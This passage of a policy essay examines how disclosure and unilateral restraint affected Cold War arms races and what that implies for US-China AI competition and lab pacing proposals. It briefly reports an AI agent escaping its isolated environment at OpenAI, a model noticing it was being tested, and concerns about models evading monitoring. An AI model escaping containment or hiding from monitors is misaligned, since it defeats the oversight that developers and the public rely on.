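Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with two Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted, without proof, that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were behind and could not see the true gap, so they built quickly, and the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965. In the satellite race, by contrast, learning the rival's position sped up the work. President Eisenhower had given speed a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite,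 in October 1957 and showed him that the race was close. The first American satellite followed within four months. These cases are better illustrations of the theory's categories than tests of them, because satellites posed little danger of a global disaster and the missile race began with a bluff, which a model of true information does not cover.

A government deciding what to disclose about AI would need to know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to rise as a technology nears completion and its builders learn exactly what remains to be done. In 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, but Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect it within ten years. Openness may therefore be safer if it begins early. The content of a disclosure matters too. Roussel and colleagues found that certainty about whether superintelligence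 is possible encourages racing, so announcing that a laboratory knows how to build it could do more harm than publishing a list of the laboratory's computers.

### The transparency–security trade-off

Neither race model accounts for what else a rival learns while checking a disclosure. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) focuses on this problem. States spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, and could save much of it by agreeing to arm less. They rarely do so, probably because they fear cheating. A state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help the rival fight.

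An agreement therefore has to meet two conditions. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If a 60 per cent chance of detection would deter cheating, and the host could safely allow inspections that gave up to a 75 per cent chance, an agreement would be possible. If deterrence required 80 per cent, no level of inspection would meet both conditions. In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

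Iraq shows how the trade-off can feed a secrecy spiral. By 1996 it had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors needed to search palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this mistake contributed to the 2003 invasion.

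Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft, which would have required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how little war material it had. During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that Soviet inspectors would gain the same access to American stealth technology. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides settled for narrower inspections, using sensors that did not reveal the design of permitted missiles.

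These three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The figure indicates how much was at stake, but it doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since the rivals had other reasons to arm. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds that political upheaval at home can make governments more willing to reach agreements, so the trade-off is not the whole explanation.

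### Ranking AI disclosures

The trade-off is worst when what is being inspected is small, easy to move, hard to tell from civilian equipment and close to other secrets. Much of AI fits this description. The same chips can run a chatbot or a weapons programme, and the evidence that a model is safe sits beside the trade secrets of the company that built it. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That could be true of a dedicated government programme, but is less plausible for a company that builds its most powerful models for ordinary customers.

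The list below ranks disclosures from least to most sensitive. The ranking is a judgement based on the arguments above, and the order in the middle could change with the state of the race.

| Disclosure | How much it reassures | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a large data centre | Little: satellites may already show it, but not its use | Little, unless it includes details of power and cooling that would help an attacker |
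| National total of computing power | Somewhat: it limits what the country could be training | Evidence of who is ahead |
| Safety findings and accident reports | Somewhat: they show what the developers fear | Some techniques that also make models more useful |
| Size and date of a large training run | Considerably: it gives warning of a stronger model | The developer's pace |
| Tests of an unreleased model for dangerous abilities | Considerably, if the rival can check them | The exact gap between the two sides |
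| Supervised use of an unreleased model | Considerably, but only about that model | Answers that a rival can learn from, and weaknesses it can attack |
| Training methods | Little: they do not show what the developer intends | A short cut to a similar model |
| Model weights | Considerably, but only about that model | The model itself, permanently |

Information lower in the table is more sensitive, but sharing it does not provide more reassurance. Training methods are particularly poor candidates for disclosure, because they help a competitor while revealing little to its government about hostile plans. Test results offer more reassurance, but sharing them is also the clearest way to reveal that a race is close.

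Even ordinary use of a model can give away more than its developer wants. For example, other companies can train their own models on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors.

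It is less clear how much the Chinese companies gained. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026), one American official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either view gives an American company a reason to restrict access and publish less. Officials in Beijing could mistake this commercial caution for military secrecy. The same concern can weaken safety reporting. METR, an independent evaluator, said in November 2026 that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because the evidence could speed up other developers.

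### The Gilpatric speech

Khrushchev's missile bluff ended with a deliberate American disclosure. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, his deputy secretary of defence, recalled in an interview held by WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that by February or March 1961 the Pentagon had concluded that the United States was ahead. Later that year, American intelligence found only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in place. The American Prospect (1994) puts the American total at 185, while Emery-Xu and colleagues give 40, but by either count the United States had at least ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

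On 21 October 1961 Gilpatric made American superiority public in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. According to extracts in Time magazine, he claimed that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), he said he wanted to show that Washington was ready for a confrontation over Berlin and to win NATO allies over to a new defence doctrine, so the speech was not an attempt to calm Moscow.

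Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had. They learned from Roswell Gilpatric's 1961 speech that the Americans knew too, so they could no longer hide their weakness behind boasts. Seven months later, Khrushchev reportedly decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, from which shorter-range weapons could reach the United States. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst who helped to draft the speech, accepted some blame for "greasing the skids" toward the Cuban missile crisis, according to the catalogue entry for Ellsberg (2022), *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961*, an extract from his memoir.

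Other accounts put more weight on American missiles near Soviet territory. In *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, Schwarz (2013) draws on historians who see the deployment of Jupiter missiles as a key reason for Khrushchev's decision. He adds that Moscow had grounds to fear a first strike, because the Kennedy administration had considered one during the 1961 Berlin crisis. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* also points to the long conflict between the United States and Cuba.

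These explanations are compatible, since the Jupiters and Gilpatric's speech both drew attention to Soviet weakness. The speech probably added to the pressure on Khrushchev, but he could have sent the missiles without it, and the order of events cannot show that it was decisive.

The case also shows a limit of the race models, in which a laggard that sees it is far behind tends to give up. Khrushchev looked for another way to catch up. An AI laggard might likewise turn to theft or sabotage, neither of which the models include. The United States also didn't relax when it knew it was ahead. Gilpatric announced in the same speech that it was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and expanding production of Minuteman missiles.

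### Safer ways to disclose

Governments and companies can reduce these dangers by choosing what to share. Safety findings are the most promising candidate. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shared technique that halved the speed a team loses by being careful would have the same effect as doubling µ. At maximum enmity, raising µ from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 33 to 8 per cent if capabilities are private, and from 42 to 23 per cent if they are public.

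The calculation assumes that both teams use the technique and that it does not help the laggard catch up. Safety research often does help the laggard, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Descriptions of failures, and of tests that detect them, are usually safer to share than training methods that fix them.

A leader might also trade knowledge for restraint instead of giving it away. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer if both sides gain more from continuing it than from breaking it.

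Disclosing only totals protects individual sites and projects. A government could publish its total computing power as a broad range, which would tell an attacker little and might conceal a very close race. But a broad range also leaves room for a secret training run, and a rival can't check a total by visiting one building. Researchers are developing technical checks that would reveal less than a visit.

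Disclosure to a few officials keeps sensitive details from other companies and countries. It does not solve the problem of a close race, because the rival still learns the size of the gap. A private promise is also easier to break than a public one.

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that inspects a site and reports only whether the host has complied. Both governments would have to trust it to report violations and keep everything else secret. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows how hard that would be. An AI inspectorate would also hold files that both countries' intelligence services badly wanted.

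## Unilateral restraint that invites a reply

A government can also try to reassure a rival by making a concession before the rival has agreed to anything. It can act at once and may not have to reveal any secrets, but the rival may take the benefit and carry on as before. Osgood wrote his GRIT rules to limit that risk. Four attempts from nuclear history are useful examples. Two drew replies within weeks, and the other two failed to persuade the governments they were aimed at.

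### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests

In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He also said that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow to work on a test ban.

Kennedy gave up little by promising not to resume atmospheric testing first. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in November 1962, the Soviet Union had finished its own in December, and neither had started again. But Moscow could easily check that he kept the promise, because an atmospheric explosion scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the test site.

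Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the authorities stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. On 2 July Khrushchev offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. His offer left out underground tests, which had blocked earlier talks because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, eight weeks after the speech. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again during the Cold War, although both kept testing underground.

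The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of the kind of theory Osgood had proposed. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), he traced a series of small moves and countermoves, including an American decision to sell wheat to the Soviet Union, and concluded that symbolic gestures had lowered tension enough for serious negotiation. He accepted that the test was only partial. The exchange slowed in the autumn, and Kennedy died in November, before it was clear whether larger concessions would follow.

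Sceptics point to other reasons for Khrushchev's reply. The Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened both leaders, who had been writing to each other about a test ban since December 1962. Khrushchev was also quarrelling openly with China. The United States and Britain had offered a ban that exempted underground tests in August 1962, so in 1963 he accepted a deal he had earlier refused. These objections weaken the claim that gestures changed Soviet attitudes. But the speech may still have affected the timing, since it let Khrushchev accept the Western offer without seeming to give way.

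### Gorbachev's test moratorium

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. He extended the halt several times, and Soviet testing did not resume until February 1987.

The Soviet moratorium was a much larger sacrifice than Kennedy's. Soviet weapons designers went without tests for a year and a half while the United States carried out more than 20. The moratorium was also fairly easy to check, because seismographs abroad could pick up all but the smallest underground explosions. In 1986 the Soviet authorities also let American scientists set up instruments near the main test site in Kazakhstan.

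The Reagan administration refused to join. Officials objected that the Soviet Union had rushed through its own tests before stopping, that small explosions might escape detection, and that the United States needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. They also remembered that the Soviet Union had abruptly resumed testing in 1961 after a pause of almost three years. Better instruments could have addressed the doubts about detection, but not the administration's wish to keep testing.

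Gorbachev tried again in October 1991 with a one-year halt to nuclear testing, and in 1992 Congress imposed an American moratorium. The offer had hardly changed in six years, but the Cold War was over and the United States had far less use for new warheads.

### The tactical withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, including about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 Lance missile warheads. It would also remove about 500 tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, leaving none aboard. Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises on artillery, short-range missiles, nuclear mines and naval weapons. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, confirmed and extended these promises in January 1992.

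Both governments had their own reasons to want this outcome. The failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that a collapsing Soviet Union might lose control of thousands of small, portable weapons. The weapons Bush was giving up also had little remaining purpose, because a Lance missile fired from western Germany would have landed in countries that were no longer enemies.

Moving quickly meant giving up verification. Russia had brought the tactical weapons home from the other former Soviet republics by the middle of 1992, but nobody outside Russia could count how many it then destroyed. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American assistant secretary of state, said that Russia had not fully kept its promises. Russian officials replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill, not legal obligations.

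Estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. American officials have more recently put Russia's at between 1,000 and 2,000. So even if Russia broke some of its promises, it made a very large cut. But the uncertainty gave each side reason to suspect the other when relations worsened, and in 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that he was moving tactical weapons into Belarus, one of the republics that had handed over such weapons three decades earlier.

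### Publishing the warhead total

On 3 May 2010 the United States disclosed that its stockpile had held 5,113 nuclear warheads the previous September, and it also published totals for earlier years. The figure excluded several thousand retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Britain soon announced a ceiling of 225 warheads for its stockpile, but Russia and China published no totals.

Russia and China had reasons to refuse. A Russian total would have drawn attention to the tactical weapons Washington already had doubts about. China had a far smaller arsenal, and its officials have long argued that a weaker nuclear power needs some secrecy to protect its forces from a surprise attack. Neither country could check the American figure, so it also gave them little new reason for trust.

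Even the United States was not consistently open. The first Trump administration stopped publishing the total in 2019. The Biden administration resumed in 2021, then released nothing more until July 2024, when it reported 3,748 warheads. Britain had meanwhile raised its ceiling and stopped publishing some of its numbers.

### Why some moves drew a reply

| Move | Cost to the first side | How easily a rival could check it | Reply | How long it lasted |
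|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to atmospheric tests, 1963 | Low: testing had already paused | Easily | A treaty in eight weeks | Through the rest of the Cold War |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985 | High: American tests continued | Fairly easily | No matching halt | About 18 months |
| Tactical withdrawals, 1991 | Moderate: many of the weapons had lost their purpose | Hardly at all | Similar Soviet promises in eight days | Large cuts, but growing doubts about Russia |
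| Warhead total, 2010 | Low | Hardly at all | A British ceiling, nothing from Russia or China | On and off |

The size of the sacrifice does not explain which moves succeeded. Gorbachev made the largest one, yet the United States kept testing, while Kennedy got a treaty after giving up very little. Kydd's theory is consistent with this, because a sacrifice may convince a rival that a state is sincere without giving the rival any reason to do the same. American officials could have believed Gorbachev was sincere and still wanted to test.

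The moves that drew a reply asked the other side for something it already wanted to do or could do easily. The two Soviet testing moratoria are the best evidence, since the same leader made much the same offer twice and the American response changed with the country's need for tests. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and governments choose moves partly because they expect an answer. Still, the pattern suggests starting with a danger both sides fear.

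Verification seems to matter more for how long an exchange of restraint lasts than for whether it starts. Bush and Gorbachev acted quickly because they did not use inspectors, but their successors were left to argue over compliance.

### Human control of weapons

The closest AI counterpart to the unilateral moves that drew a reply is a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to do the same. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

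China gave up little by replying, since no leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. This limits what Washington could learn from the reply, because a government planning to use AI aggressively in every other kind of warfare could have made the same statement. Neither side can inspect the other's command system, and even if a person makes the final decision, software may have chosen which warnings that person sees.

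Two years later the leaders appeared to go further. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

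The scope of the November agreement is unclear even from Bessent's description. He first said that people should take part in *any* military decision AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in *major* military actions. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might cover only the order to begin an attack. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

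Other American policy remained competitive. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the summit, and Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. He insisted that competition would not affect the agreement. That is possible, since the superpowers signed the 1963 treaty in the middle of an arms race. But they could detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, whereas the absence of a human decision leaves no comparable evidence.

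### Showing that a leading state will not dominate

Keeping a person in charge would not reassure a rival who fears that person's intentions. Patell and Guest address that fear by presenting restraint as in America's own interest, because frightened rivals might otherwise start a preventive war. They note that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

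A simplified version of their model shows how large the penalty for breaking a public pledge must be. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 10 from dominating its rival and lose 4, in reputation and support, for breaking its pledge. It will make the pledge, wait until it is strong enough, and break it for a net gain of 6. If the penalty is above 10, even an aggressive state will keep its pledge, and the rival can relax without knowing which type of state it faces.

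A penalty that large may not be feasible, so Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make domination difficult or impossible for the United States itself. Developers might remove model abilities that would help with domination, such as designing new weapons or carrying out devastating cyberattacks. Or they might build models that refuse to help with such work even when the government asks.

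Such a guarantee could fail at almost every stage. Users can often get around a model's refusals. A model that helps only with ordinary science might still produce an invention that an army could use, and one that obeys the rule might help build a successor that does not. A rival would also have to be sure that every advanced model it knows about obeys the rule and that no others exist. Checking for hidden models could require tracking large amounts of American computing power.

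Some less ambitious measures would rely on documents and institutions. A developer could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, which sets out how it wants a model to behave. The government could publish rules for its own use of AI, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and reduce the secrecy of Special Access Programs, which protect its most sensitive weapons. The secretary of defence can currently limit reporting on some of these programmes to a few members of Congress and their staff.

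Congress could also strengthen its control over the use of force. Presidents have often begun limited military operations without its approval and reported to it within 48 hours. Patell and Guest point out that drafting such a law would be difficult. One earlier bill applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and finish in a day. That bill and two others they cite never became law.

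Their most speculative proposals would make a state risk losing physical assets if it broke its promise. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked. This avoids one weakness of an ordinary deposit, which an aggressive state could collect on the agreed date before breaking its promise. But a state with overwhelming military power might take the chips back by force.

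Active shields are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, or only within set borders. The border rule would be easier to build, because a missile's location can be determined more reliably than who started a war. An automatic degradation system would instead disable something valuable, such as the power supply to military data centres, if it detected an American first strike. The Iran nuclear deal offers a rough precedent, since a complaint from one party would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted otherwise, though a false alarm in a military system could be far more damaging.

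Patell and Guest discuss verification in general terms. Applying the question to each proposal gives the following results:

| Measure | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty in a model specification | The published text, and the behaviour of models they can use | A government copy retrained without the rule |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The law and the votes | Covert action, and whether a president would obey in a crisis |
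| Less secrecy for weapons programmes | The published rules | Which programmes exist |
| Chips held abroad | The number of chips at the site | How much computing power remains at home |
| Active shields | The design of a weapon, if inspectors could examine it | Other weapons without the restriction |
| Automatic degradation | The presence of the switch, with intrusive access | Replacement systems that it does not control |

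The measures that foreigners can check most easily tend to restrict the government least. A statute is public, but a later Congress can repeal it. Hardware restrictions would constrain the government more, but inspectors would need access to weapons and data centres, which brings back the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Even announcing some of these measures could frighten a rival, who may take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that the weapons are close.

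A modest signal may be enough for a rival that is unsure of the danger, so no single measure needs to be conclusive. Patell and Guest suggest combining several weak measures. The least speculative of these, such as stronger congressional oversight, would be useful even if the United States never gained a decisive lead, so they are sensible places to start.

### The companies' exchange on pacing

American AI companies have begun acting on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow down together in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI carries out, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also said it planned to give independent evaluators access comparable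 to that of its own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from the isolated environment it was running in.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's successive models predict text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

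OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the proposal on 30 November. They wanted laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. They said they wanted others to join because a cautious laboratory falls behind without shared rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals discussed in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get all the leading developers to agree.

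Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki's disclosure, published Anthropic's own figures in return and questioned whether they were a suitable basis for a limit.

#### What the figures measure

Both companies reported pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

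The table's figures come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
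| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies' model losses are not comparable, because each computed them on its own text. The capability scores are only roughly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models in their public configuration.

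#### Whether a limit on loss would work

The table illustrates Kaplan's first objection. A limit set between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Pretraining loss does not measure that stage.

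Capping perplexity could still slow progress. Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as capability at the frontier. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap pushed developers to work harder on everything else.

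Kaplan's second objection is that developers could get round the limit. According to 机器之心, he said a laboratory could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, without weakening the final product. Customers do not pay for low loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, giving the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. They still think the limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing down.

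He also argued that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining helps models reason without writing their reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor.

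Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure how well finished models can evade monitoring and how much of AI research they do. He also wants companies to host outside evaluators and to wait some days before using a new model to help develop the next one. The evaluators may matter most to a foreign government, which now has to take the published losses on trust because it has neither the models nor the text that the companies used.

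#### How a rival might read the exchange

Anthropic answered OpenAI's disclosure in 12 days. This fits the nuclear cases, since Amodei had already called for pacing and Anthropic could match the disclosure without accepting the proposed limit. 机器之心 also reported that on 30 November Amodei had promised to delay pretraining of Anthropic's next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (methods for making AI act as its developers intend). A rival would find it hard to tell such a delay from an ordinary change of schedule. Independent evaluators could confirm the delay, but only to those who trusted them.

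The figures also revealed how far the companies' private work had advanced. In an article about slowing down, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 6.9 points above its best released one. 机器之心 ran a headline saying that Anthropic had exposed three generations of extremely powerful internal models. One headline isn't evidence of what Chinese officials think, but it shows how easily readers can take a gesture of restraint as news about a race.

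Officials in Beijing would also have to compare the companies' statements with those of Treasury Secretary Bessent. Within two weeks, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead, and the heads of two of those laboratories argued for limits or promised a delay. Suspicious officials could conclude that the government would overrule the companies, or that the companies were trying to slow their competitors. Even a company's sincere promise about its own models would not commit Washington to restraint.

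### A first stage between governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, sketch a staged route by which the two governments might make such promises themselves. They want an eventual international halt to the development of superintelligence, but they present this route to it as one hypothetical possibility and do not recommend it as a plan.

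The first stage contains no limit on AI development. It has five parts:

- The two heads of state issue a joint declaration on responsible AI. They promise to avoid certain uses, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems.
- Their governments monitor AI development, share relevant information and make limited public disclosures about new risks.
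- Each government tracks AI chips and research at home and declares some of the results.
- Researchers begin developing ways to verify later commitments.
- The two governments open talks with other interested countries and support international safety research.

Later stages would bring secure communication lines, confidential reports and notice of large training runs, and only then agreed limits. Starting with a joint declaration has a practical advantage over a unilateral pause, because neither side has to go first. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so pausing for six weeks would be a substantial sacrifice for one laboratory.

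The pledge on cyberattacks most resembles the nuclear moves that drew replies, because both countries depend on vulnerable power grids and hospitals. It would be harder to check than a ban on atmospheric tests, since investigators may be able to tell that an attack has happened without knowing which government ordered it, or whether a criminal group acted alone. The pledge also would not stop either side from quietly preparing an attack.

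The human-control statements of 2024 and 2026 cover part of the proposed declaration, and the September agreement on a safety channel anticipates part of the second stage. Verification research is the least visible item but may prove the most useful. If researchers start it while the promises are still modest, the two governments could have some means of checking larger ones, which Bush and Gorbachev lacked in 1991.

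## Advance notice, inspections and overflights: the European record

From 1975, the members of NATO, the Warsaw Pact and Europe's neutral states gave one another notice of large military exercises, and from 1987 they could also send officers to inspect one another's military activities. The American and Soviet armies therefore had some practice with inspection by 1991, although Bush and Gorbachev sent no inspectors to check that year's withdrawals.

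Military exercises worried European governments because an army preparing to invade looks much like an army in training. In 1968 the Warsaw Pact held manoeuvres in and around Czechoslovakia before invading it. Advance notice helps a neighbouring government tell the two apart. If it has been told that 20,000 troops will train near a certain town in May, it can treat their arrival as expected. If troops turn up unannounced, or stay past their announced departure date, it has an early reason to take precautions.

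### From voluntary notice to compulsory inspection

Thirty-five states agreed on the first rules at the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), a negotiation between the two blocs and the neutral countries. In the *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, they promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. The notice had to give the purpose, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. Governments could invite foreign observers, but each host decided how many could come and on what conditions.

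The Soviet Union gave up little. It was expected to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders, which left out most of its territory. Governments did not have to report troop movements that were not part of a manoeuvre, and they gave notice of manoeuvres only on "a voluntary basis".

The same 35 states adopted much stricter rules eleven years later, in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986). They doubled the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and applied the rules to all of Europe. They also required states to invite observers to larger exercises. Every November, each state had to send the others a calendar of its exercises for the next year. It could hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops only if the calendar listed it, and one with more than 75,000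 only if it had also given notice a year before that calendar was due. A government could therefore hold an exercise of any size if it gave enough notice.

The greatest change was the right to inspect. A state that doubted a neighbour's compliance could name an area and ask to inspect it. The neighbour had to agree within 24 hours and admit the team within 36 hours of the request. It could dispute the reasons for the inspection but could not delay it on those grounds. Up to four inspectors had 48 hours to survey the area on the ground, from the air or both, with their own maps, cameras and binoculars. Their government then sent a report to all the other states. The host could close off sensitive sites, and it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country.

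Negotiators spent many hours on these details. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, they wanted to be sure an American team flying over the Soviet Union would go exactly where it asked.

The first Vienna Document, in 1990, added an annual exchange of data on each state's forces and major weapons, with "evaluation visits" to check the data. It also let governments ask about unusual military activity. The state they asked had 48 hours to reply, and if the answer did not satisfy them, they could call a meeting. Later versions lowered the thresholds and began counting armoured vehicles and artillery as well as troops and tanks.

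| Agreement | Notice | Size that required notice | Observers | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 troops | If the host chose to invite them | None |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory for larger exercises | Up to three a year, without a right of refusal |
| Vienna, 1990 | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | Compulsory for larger exercises | The same, plus visits to check data |
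| Vienna, 1992 to 2011 | 42 days | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | The same, plus visits to check data |

### A good record at first

Governments largely kept the Stockholm rules, even before the Cold War ended. In 1987, the rules' first year, the Warsaw Pact held eight exercises large enough to require observers and NATO held nine. Britain sent observers to all of them, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of the British Parliament. A British defence minister later said that Warsaw Pact exercises had complied with the rules (Hansard, 1989), and in December 1990 another minister called inspections "a routine and regular part" of the system (Hansard, 1990). Although British ministers had some reason to present an agreement they had signed as a success, they had little reason to flatter the Warsaw Pact.

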